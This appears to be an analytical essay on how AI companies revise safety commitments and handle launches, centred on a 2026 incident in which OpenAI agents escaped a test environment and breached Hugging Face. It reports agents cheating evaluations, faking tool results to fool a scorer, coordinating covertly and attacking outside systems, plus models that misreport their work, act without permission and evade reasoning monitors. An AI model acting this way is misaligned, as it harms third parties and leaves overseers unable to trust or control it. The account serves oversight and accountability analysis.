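Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April 2 and July 8, strengthening it in some ways and weakening it in others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to order an outside review and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not ordered one for the August report. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction.

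Other changes weakened checks inside the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic required separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report, but by version 3.4 it promised only to ask for internal feedback. It had also promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and had pointed out that they could object if the public version was misleading. Version 3.4 guarantees this access to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's reasons, that it was growing and that some of the material was highly sensitive, are reasonable, but fewer employees are now guaranteed the access they would need to spot a misleading omission.

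It isn't always possible to say whether a new definition is weaker. Version 3.0's higher weapons threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 raised the skill required of the model, which must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. But it also extended the threshold to less destructive weapons, those capable of damage comparable to COVID-19's.

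The July revision made the AI research threshold clearer. A model still crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic now measures against both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without it. Suppose AI capabilities improved ninefold a year at their fastest before AI contributed much. Progress then gets harder, and people working alone would manage only a threefold improvement a year, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the expected pace, because one year now brings the gain that would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold still isn't met, because doubling the earlier record would take an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9 = 81).

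Anthropic gives a coherent reason for this, which is that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may stay steady. But the revision took effect on July 8, a week before the next Risk Report's cutoff date for assessing models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, so Anthropic may have been within 2% of a doubling when it adjusted the definition of one.

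The new definition didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. Zinner reports that on November 10 the company said in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself. This may matter because the duty to seek outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed it. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had not moved the threshold again by December 2, when it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

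### The case for giving up the promise

In Williams and Freund's summary, Karnofsky argues that the old policy gave the company a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The finding was also a matter of judgment, and the people making it worked for the company. When the evidence was ambiguous, they could keep deciding, without lying, that the model hadn't quite reached the threshold. A strict rule can therefore make detection less reliable, and the other three steps can't begin without detection.

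Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. Under the old policy, it repeatedly found that its models had not crossed the research threshold, while conceding that this was getting harder to judge. Nine months after removing the most burdensome consequences of crossing a threshold, it declared a more demanding threshold met, before any single model had clearly crossed it. Its models had also improved by then, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

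The evidence about biological risk can be very ambiguous. Anthropic says that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the models are safe. But passing them doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials with real materials would be better evidence, but they take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish. Under a strict rule, the company would have to make a very expensive decision without clear evidence that its models were either safe or dangerous.

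A single company may also be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which concludes that the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had never fully defined its higher levels, so it could have hidden the problem by defining them in a way it was sure to pass. It deserves some credit for changing the policy openly.

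The last part of the case is that one company's pause may not make anyone safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful lab serves 30 of every 100 users and adds 1 unit of risk for each, while its rivals serve the other 70 and add 3 units for each. The total is 240 units (30 × 1 + 70 × 3). If the careful lab pauses and all its users move to the rivals, the total rises to 300. The pause lowers the total only if it leads rivals or governments to cut the risk per user by more than a fifth, from 3 units to below 2.4.

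This reasoning works best for misuse by customers, who can switch to another lab's model. It works less well for an accident inside a lab, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, because if a lab doesn't run such a model, the accident can't happen there.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to understate how much risk its own models added.

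### Why critics call it a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This is Kydland and Prescott's patent problem. People who joined or defended Anthropic because it promised to stop can't take back those years of work or support, however candid the company is later. Williams and Freund write that they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If well-informed observers discounted the promise, removing it changed less than it seemed to, but then the promise had misled everyone else.

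Anthropic also gave up the promise before testing it. It concedes that the situation its policy describes, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments or rivals to act, and that a Risk Report with the same conclusion would get much less attention.

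Another objection is that Anthropic left out promises it could have kept whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or spending for the goals in the Roadmap, or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have put Anthropic far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem, which explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

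After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused general release of its new advanced models. Its chief executive announced the pause on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This shows that a company can pause without a binding rule. But Anthropic's policy only allows the pause and doesn't require it, so the same leaders can end it when they like.

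### Other companies, and attempts to keep score

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception for cases where rivals are less careful. It is narrower than Anthropic's October 2024 exception in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. OpenAI must also announce any use of the clause, so outsiders would know when to ask for its reasons. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

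*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still reach only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said clearly which capabilities would make them pause development.

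The grades depend on the researchers' idea of good risk management, and a framework can score well without anyone following it. The study graded the texts at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they were getting weaker. But it came out before version 3.0 and suggests that clear rules for pausing were already rare, so Anthropic moved closer to the rest of the industry when it dropped its promise.

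In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on how well they had kept eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onward, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%; eleven companies scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses. Still, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, and security is the area where outsiders are least able to check what such a change does in practice.

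A third-party review in the summer of 2026 found that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols", according to Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). "Quietly" fairly describes Anthropic's amended footnote of May 2025, but not version 3.0, which the company announced and defended at length.

### Telling learning from retreat

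Calder's revision was dishonest because the company had learned how burdensome its rule was but nothing new about the danger. By that measure, Anthropic's longer testing interval looks like learning, since a year of experience had shown that rushed tests were poor. Its narrower security standard looks more like a retreat, because Anthropic could have made its argument about insiders at any time but made it eight days before the standard applied.

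Version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were difficult to measure, which was a good reason to make them clearer but not to raise them. The decision to drop the pause commitment rested mainly on rivals, politics and the cost of the safeguards. Those are real considerations, but none of them made the models less dangerous. The critics have the better case on this point, even if Williams and Freund are right that it is better to abandon a promise openly than to pretend to keep it.

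A company that wanted to show it was learning could publish, with each revision, an assessment of its current models under the old wording. Anthropic could have done this in February 2026 by saying whether it still thought Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold, and how confident it was. Readers could then see whether the new wording had changed the assessment of a model already in use.

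Anthropic could also give notice before loosening a rule. Its policy allows a new version to take effect on the day it appears, so the company can loosen a rule and rely on the change at once. With a six-month delay on loosening, Claude Opus 4 would have launched under the broader security standard, and the old research threshold would have remained in force until late August 2026. The delay would sometimes have kept a badly drafted rule in force for longer, but Anthropic could have reduced that problem by letting stricter rules take effect immediately.

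## Product launches, withdrawals and pressure from customers

A company can also keep its safety rules unchanged but rush the required tests to meet a launch date. Anthropic dates and explains its revisions, but a rushed test usually becomes public only if staff complain or the product goes wrong. The known cases are therefore disproportionately failures.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The launch was an early test of the framework OpenAI had published five months before. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that the team testing for catastrophic risks had felt pressured to finish in one week. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and concluded, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI has since replaced both the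 model and that version of the framework.

OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team told the paper that they had completed the tests, but that the company was rethinking its approach. But in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days, which the company attributed to more efficient, automated tests.

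On August 8, 2024, almost three months after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI rated the model medium risk for persuasion and low risk in every other area. The framework allowed release at medium, so OpenAI probably didn't rush out a model that its rules would have blocked. But it had set the launch date before it had the results, and it seems unlikely that a borderline result would have changed that date.

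### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free, but Google had not published a model card (its term for a system card). *Fortune* pointed out that this seemed to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits, including the one in Seoul. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

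Google published a six-page model card 22 days after the launch, on April 16. The card didn't mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honoring them and that the model had gone through rigorous checks.

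Google may well have done its testing on time, but the missing information mattered because a fuller report later that year disclosed that the model had set off the framework's early-warning alert for cyberattacks. If a release labelled "experimental" didn't count as the kind the disclosure rule covered, nobody had to waive the rule. NASA's decision not to classify seal erosion as an anomaly had the same effect. Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro that November, when it published the model card on launch day.

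### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best documented of these cases, because the company published a frank account of it, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when that harms them. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

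Before the launch, automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern, and the company relied on the good results and launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call." The testers were in roughly the same position as Robert Lund on the night before the Challenger launch, when his customer wanted proof to back up his worry.

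OpenAI released the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began a rollback (withdrawing a released model or returning users to an earlier version), which took about 24 hours. OpenAI handled the withdrawal well but had been wrong to launch the update. It promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also said it would test for sycophancy and let some users try updates early.

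A company can easily roll back a model when the previous version is still running and most people prefer it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained about losing the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI hadn't removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, so restoring it didn't override a safety rule. But the episode shows how quickly customers can get a withdrawal reversed, even when the model they have grown attached to has a known tendency to please them.

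### Grok's image editor

Elon Musk's company xAI took longer to restrict a product that was doing more obvious harm. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. xAI's usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

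Reuters reported that Musk at first reacted with laughing emojis to pictures edited to show famous people, including himself, in bikinis. On January 3, he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 9, X limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this just turned an unlawful feature into a "premium service." On January 14, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, X said it would stop all users from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothing.

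xAI took 16 days from December 29 to announce this restriction, while OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a chatbot that was merely too flattering. Reuters reporters who tested Grok a few weeks after the announcement could still get sexualized pictures of people, even after telling it that the subjects hadn't consented. The ban in the usage policy had existed only on paper, and the announced fix was also only partly enforced.

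None of this involved a capability threshold, since frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with mass-casualty dangers. It is evidence about execution and motive. xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day without a new filter, but it would have lost a popular feature.

### A launch OpenAI called off

By contrast, OpenAI scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on September 28, 2026, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference, DevDay, was the next day (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

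Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model had got worse in two ways, as quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want. It was more deceptive, and Stanciuc reports that it sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

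The model was less lazy, an improvement that may be connected to the failures. A model that tries harder to finish a job will run into more barriers and have more to explain afterward. If so, OpenAI couldn't have fixed the behavior just by removing a defect, because part of the problem came from something customers wanted.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it described a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. A 0% result doesn't rule out occasional overstepping. If OpenAI had run 100 cases, a model that oversteps 3% of the time would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of passing them all.

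OpenAI had also updated some of its alignment evaluations. On September 22, it added a note about the change to GPT-6 Astra's system card, with the model's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). A company needs to rerun the old model to tell whether a new one scored lower because it is worse or because the test is harder. The cancellation became public six days later, so OpenAI may have been using the new tests to compare the cancelled model with GPT-6 Astra, though it gave no scores when it announced the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also quotes Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar," which is hard to check without knowing what standard OpenAI used.

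### Who made the decision

Jain explained the decision, but neither she nor the news reports said who made it. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate. If the company followed it, the safety staff persuaded the leadership. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the staff could have stopped the launch if the leadership had disagreed.

No outside body seems to have forced OpenAI to scrap Astra 6.1. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credits OpenAI for it, but finds it alarming that a private company was making such a decision at all. He points out that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. He also doubts that OpenAI's competitors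 would be as careful.

### How much public scrutiny explains

OpenAI was under unusually heavy scrutiny at the time. Its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal in June and breached Hugging Face in July, and by late September it had suspended the training in which its most capable models use tools. Altman had also joined Anthropic's chief executive and others that month in calling for slower AI development. Jackson notes that, on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked software projects in simulations, using fake identities and malicious code, and had made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Releasing a successor that did even worse on alignment would have been very hard to defend.

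A more cynical theory is that OpenAI wanted the publicity. Jackson thinks this is unlikely, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users responded by promising to move to Anthropic. Reece suspects that OpenAI coordinated the *Journal* article to lower expectations before DevDay. That's plausible, but it would explain when OpenAI announced the decision rather than why it made it.

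Scrutiny doesn't explain everything, since it didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, after both breaches. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that this model was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. OpenAI also had a relevant check in place before the September controversy. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

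But the two launches weren't equally valuable. GPT-6 Astra was a big advance with which OpenAI hoped to overtake Anthropic, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced a model that was about a month old. OpenAI also had another new model to sell, the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released at DevDay on September 29 (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). OpenAI advertises it in *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price.

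Under the invented payoffs used earlier, OpenAI had less than usual to lose by stopping and more than usual to lose by going ahead. The test results gave it a reason to cancel, and the scrutiny probably made that reason harder to dismiss. I think the cancellation is real evidence that a safety test can stop a launch at OpenAI, though weaker evidence than cancelling GPT-6 Astra would have been.

OpenAI had held back a model at least once before. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight model in years, one that anyone could download and run, the week before the planned launch. Altman said the team needed more time to test "high-risk areas," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI can't roll back a model once people have their own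 copies. It released the model on August 5, after a delay of only a few weeks.

### The model that came next

The cancellation does not show that OpenAI kept the same bar for later releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on November 17. According to the system card, as summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

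The omissions are awkward for OpenAI because one of Jain's two objections to GPT-6.1 Astra was how it reported its work to users. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much more honest than the canceled model, but without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem OpenAI fixed and how much it decided to accept.

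A standard of "about as good as the last model" can also let behavior get steadily worse without anyone changing the standard. Suppose each new model misreports its work 10% more often than the one before, and the company treats each increase as no change. After seven releases, the rate has nearly doubled (1.1^7 ≈ 1.95). This is an example of what Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground if models are getting better at recognizing tests and their work is getting riskier.

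### David Robinson's resignation

By early October, soon after the cancellation, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned. He called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

Robinson's criticism is more credible than most because the person who writes up the tests sees what staff knew before a launch and what they had time to check. It is still one person's judgment, and "broken" can't be verified the way a missed deadline can. A good recent example supports OpenAI's reply. Both can be right, because a company can make the right decision about one model even if the everyday work that produces its evidence is done poorly.

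### When the pressure comes from a government

Anthropic kept a commitment in its dispute with the Pentagon despite the consequences. The Defense Department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After the department's deadline passed on February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

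Anthropic sued, and the early rulings split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. Neither ruling settled the case, and on September 3 the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

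On February 24, three days before that deadline, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone does little good if rivals carry on. The same argument applied to the Pentagon dispute, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline, though OpenAI said the deal contained similar limits. Anthropic still kept its limits, probably in part because they were easy to understand. Its staff and customers would have known at once if it had given in, without having to interpret an ambiguous test.

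On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and scheduled the wider release for July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

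The June order was an unplanned test of whether Anthropic could withdraw its models, and the company passed in that the models came down and stayed down for 19 days. It did not test the company's own willingness to stop, because the government made the decision. For a rollback plan, the more useful figure is the number of hours between the order and the last request the models answered, including requests through cloud providers and other companies' products. If a model had to be withdrawn because of a stolen password or a new jailbreak, most of the harm could happen in those hours.

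## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had to discover this for itself and decide what to do. In contrast, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that June, it told the company what to stop and when.

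The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that times many of the events to the minute, so outsiders can follow much of both the attack and the company's response.

### What staff saw and when they acted

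| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response | Days until it began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders who handle the July 5 incident still don't know about the message board | 54 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the test | 22 |
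| July 5 | Responders find an administrator-level compromise of an internal service | They take the service offline and rebuild it, and cyber tests resume on July 7 | 14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data | 3 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool raises another alert | Responders begin stopping the tests that afternoon | 0 |

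The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. It began about 46 days after the first sighting, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after the July 5 discovery. A stronger response from OpenAI during any of those periods might have prevented it.

The delay also affected what the models learned. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents had the message board and the unauthorized internet access. It later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A quick response in May could have kept some of this behavior out of the model.

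### What OpenAI detected and what it missed

OpenAI staff noticed trouble three times before the breach. In June they worked out much of what was happening when they traced an alert to a cyber test in which agents, each meant to work alone, were leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. The company's responders identified this message board eight days before the July 5 response, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response weren't aware of it or its significance. This looks like what Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

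Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the breach. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The July 19 alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Responders made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

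OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for these tests, leaving out the filters that block customers from doing dangerous cyber work. That part of the decision was reasonable, since OpenAI's framework depends on seeing what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

But OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, says the company was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. The purpose of the tests didn't require leaving them out, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't make a model refuse anything. If anything, a model with fewer restraints needs closer watching. The agents' reasoning would also have been easy to interpret. For example,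 one agent that declined to join in described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking".

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so they might do worse on unfamiliar behavior. An internal team had also seen related behavior about 46 days before the breach, so better monitoring will help only if the company does more with an alert than it did in June.

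### Why the tests kept running

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the technical report doesn't say whether anyone used it before July 19. OpenAI is now adding severity-based triggers and clarifying which teams must respond and who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. These changes suggest that the plan lacked these details and that not everyone knew in June who could stop a test.

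In June, on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required". This wording suggests they treated continuing as the default and looked for a reason to stop. Robert Lund faced the same burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch, but he at least knew he was taking part in a decision about whether to stop.

The on-call staff should not be judged too harshly. Suppose a security team gets 50 such alerts a year, one of which precedes a serious breach, and pausing a test to investigate takes a day. Pausing every time would lose 50 days of testing, while letting the tests continue would be the right call for 49 of the 50 alerts. Pausing is still the better policy if a breach would do more damage than losing 50 days of testing, but an individual on call has little reason to see it that way.

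Hindsight also makes the signals look clearer than they were. In late May, an agent leaving notes for other agents may have seemed merely odd. OpenAI's report includes the alerts that turned out to matter but not the others that staff were handling. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

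This defense weakens as the incident goes on. By June 27 responders knew that agents were communicating when they shouldn't and using the internal service to move around the network. By July 5 they had evidence that someone or something had taken control of that service, and they revoked the agents' credentials. They fixed the flaws they had found and told the service's developer, but they didn't keep the tests off until they understood why it had happened.

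The restart on July 7 is therefore the hardest decision to defend. Some of the repairs worked, since three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. But by 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the cyber test completely and cut off outbound network access from the research environment. Doing the same on July 5 would have delayed the tests, but it would probably have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face on July 11.

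The two documents OpenAI published on August 26 differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, OpenAI says they "should have", and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The technical report may be more cautious for legal reasons. Outside counsel took part in the response, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). "Should have" is the more accurate wording for July 5, and probably for June 27.

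### Warnings from employees

*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures (*Times* story republished in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

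A longer Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for them. He also acknowledged that it needs to move faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development and was making changes to improve security in research and testing.

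The emails are good evidence because the employees wrote them before anyone knew the outcome, and the reporters read them. The complaint was also specific, and in August OpenAI confirmed something close to it: its reasoning monitors had not been running on the tests that went wrong. The claim that nothing changed afterward is weaker because it rests on the word of anonymous employees. No one outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings executives received about problems that never occurred.

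If the account is accurate, the executives' answer is more troubling than the missed alerts. On-call staff in June may not have understood the alerts, but the executives had the problem explained to them and gave a commercial reason for continuing. As with GPT-4o two years earlier, OpenAI made its tests fit a launch date it had already chosen, when the tests should have helped it decide when to release the model.

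OpenAI could also react poorly at first to warnings from outsiders. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told the company that they had found a way into its systems. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, responded with scorn in a shared chat channel, though he later apologized and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Employees told the *Times* that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman isn't closely involved. Altman has the final say on releases under the framework, so the person with the most authority to delay a launch may not have had direct knowledge of the evidence for delaying it.

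### How quickly the agents moved

METR investigated the agents' behavior together with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behavior but not the company's response, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. More than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message, and within four hours the group had a cheat that worked on every task. After one agent found a way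 to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

The agents went from their first message on the rebuilt board to the breach in about three days. A company that takes days to pass information between teams can't keep up with that. The eight days between the June 27 alert and the July 5 incident would be a fairly ordinary delay in a large organization.

METR and Redwood also found that agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. In at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, agents deliberately made a tool appear to return a false result. The fakes were all easy to notice, and agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators found no case in which an agent managed to alter the original transcripts. Still, the attempts threaten one of the advantages AI labs have over other industries, since complete logs help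 investigators reconstruct an accident only if the models can't edit them.

### Stopping the tests

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert on July 19 at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents did considerable damage inside OpenAI. In one of the worst events, which the technical report dates to 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

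Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, the teams would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, unless they could show that the alarm was false. But the new rule is tied to alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, and the July 19 alert came from a different cybersecurity tool, so it isn't clear that the same alert would trigger the rule today.

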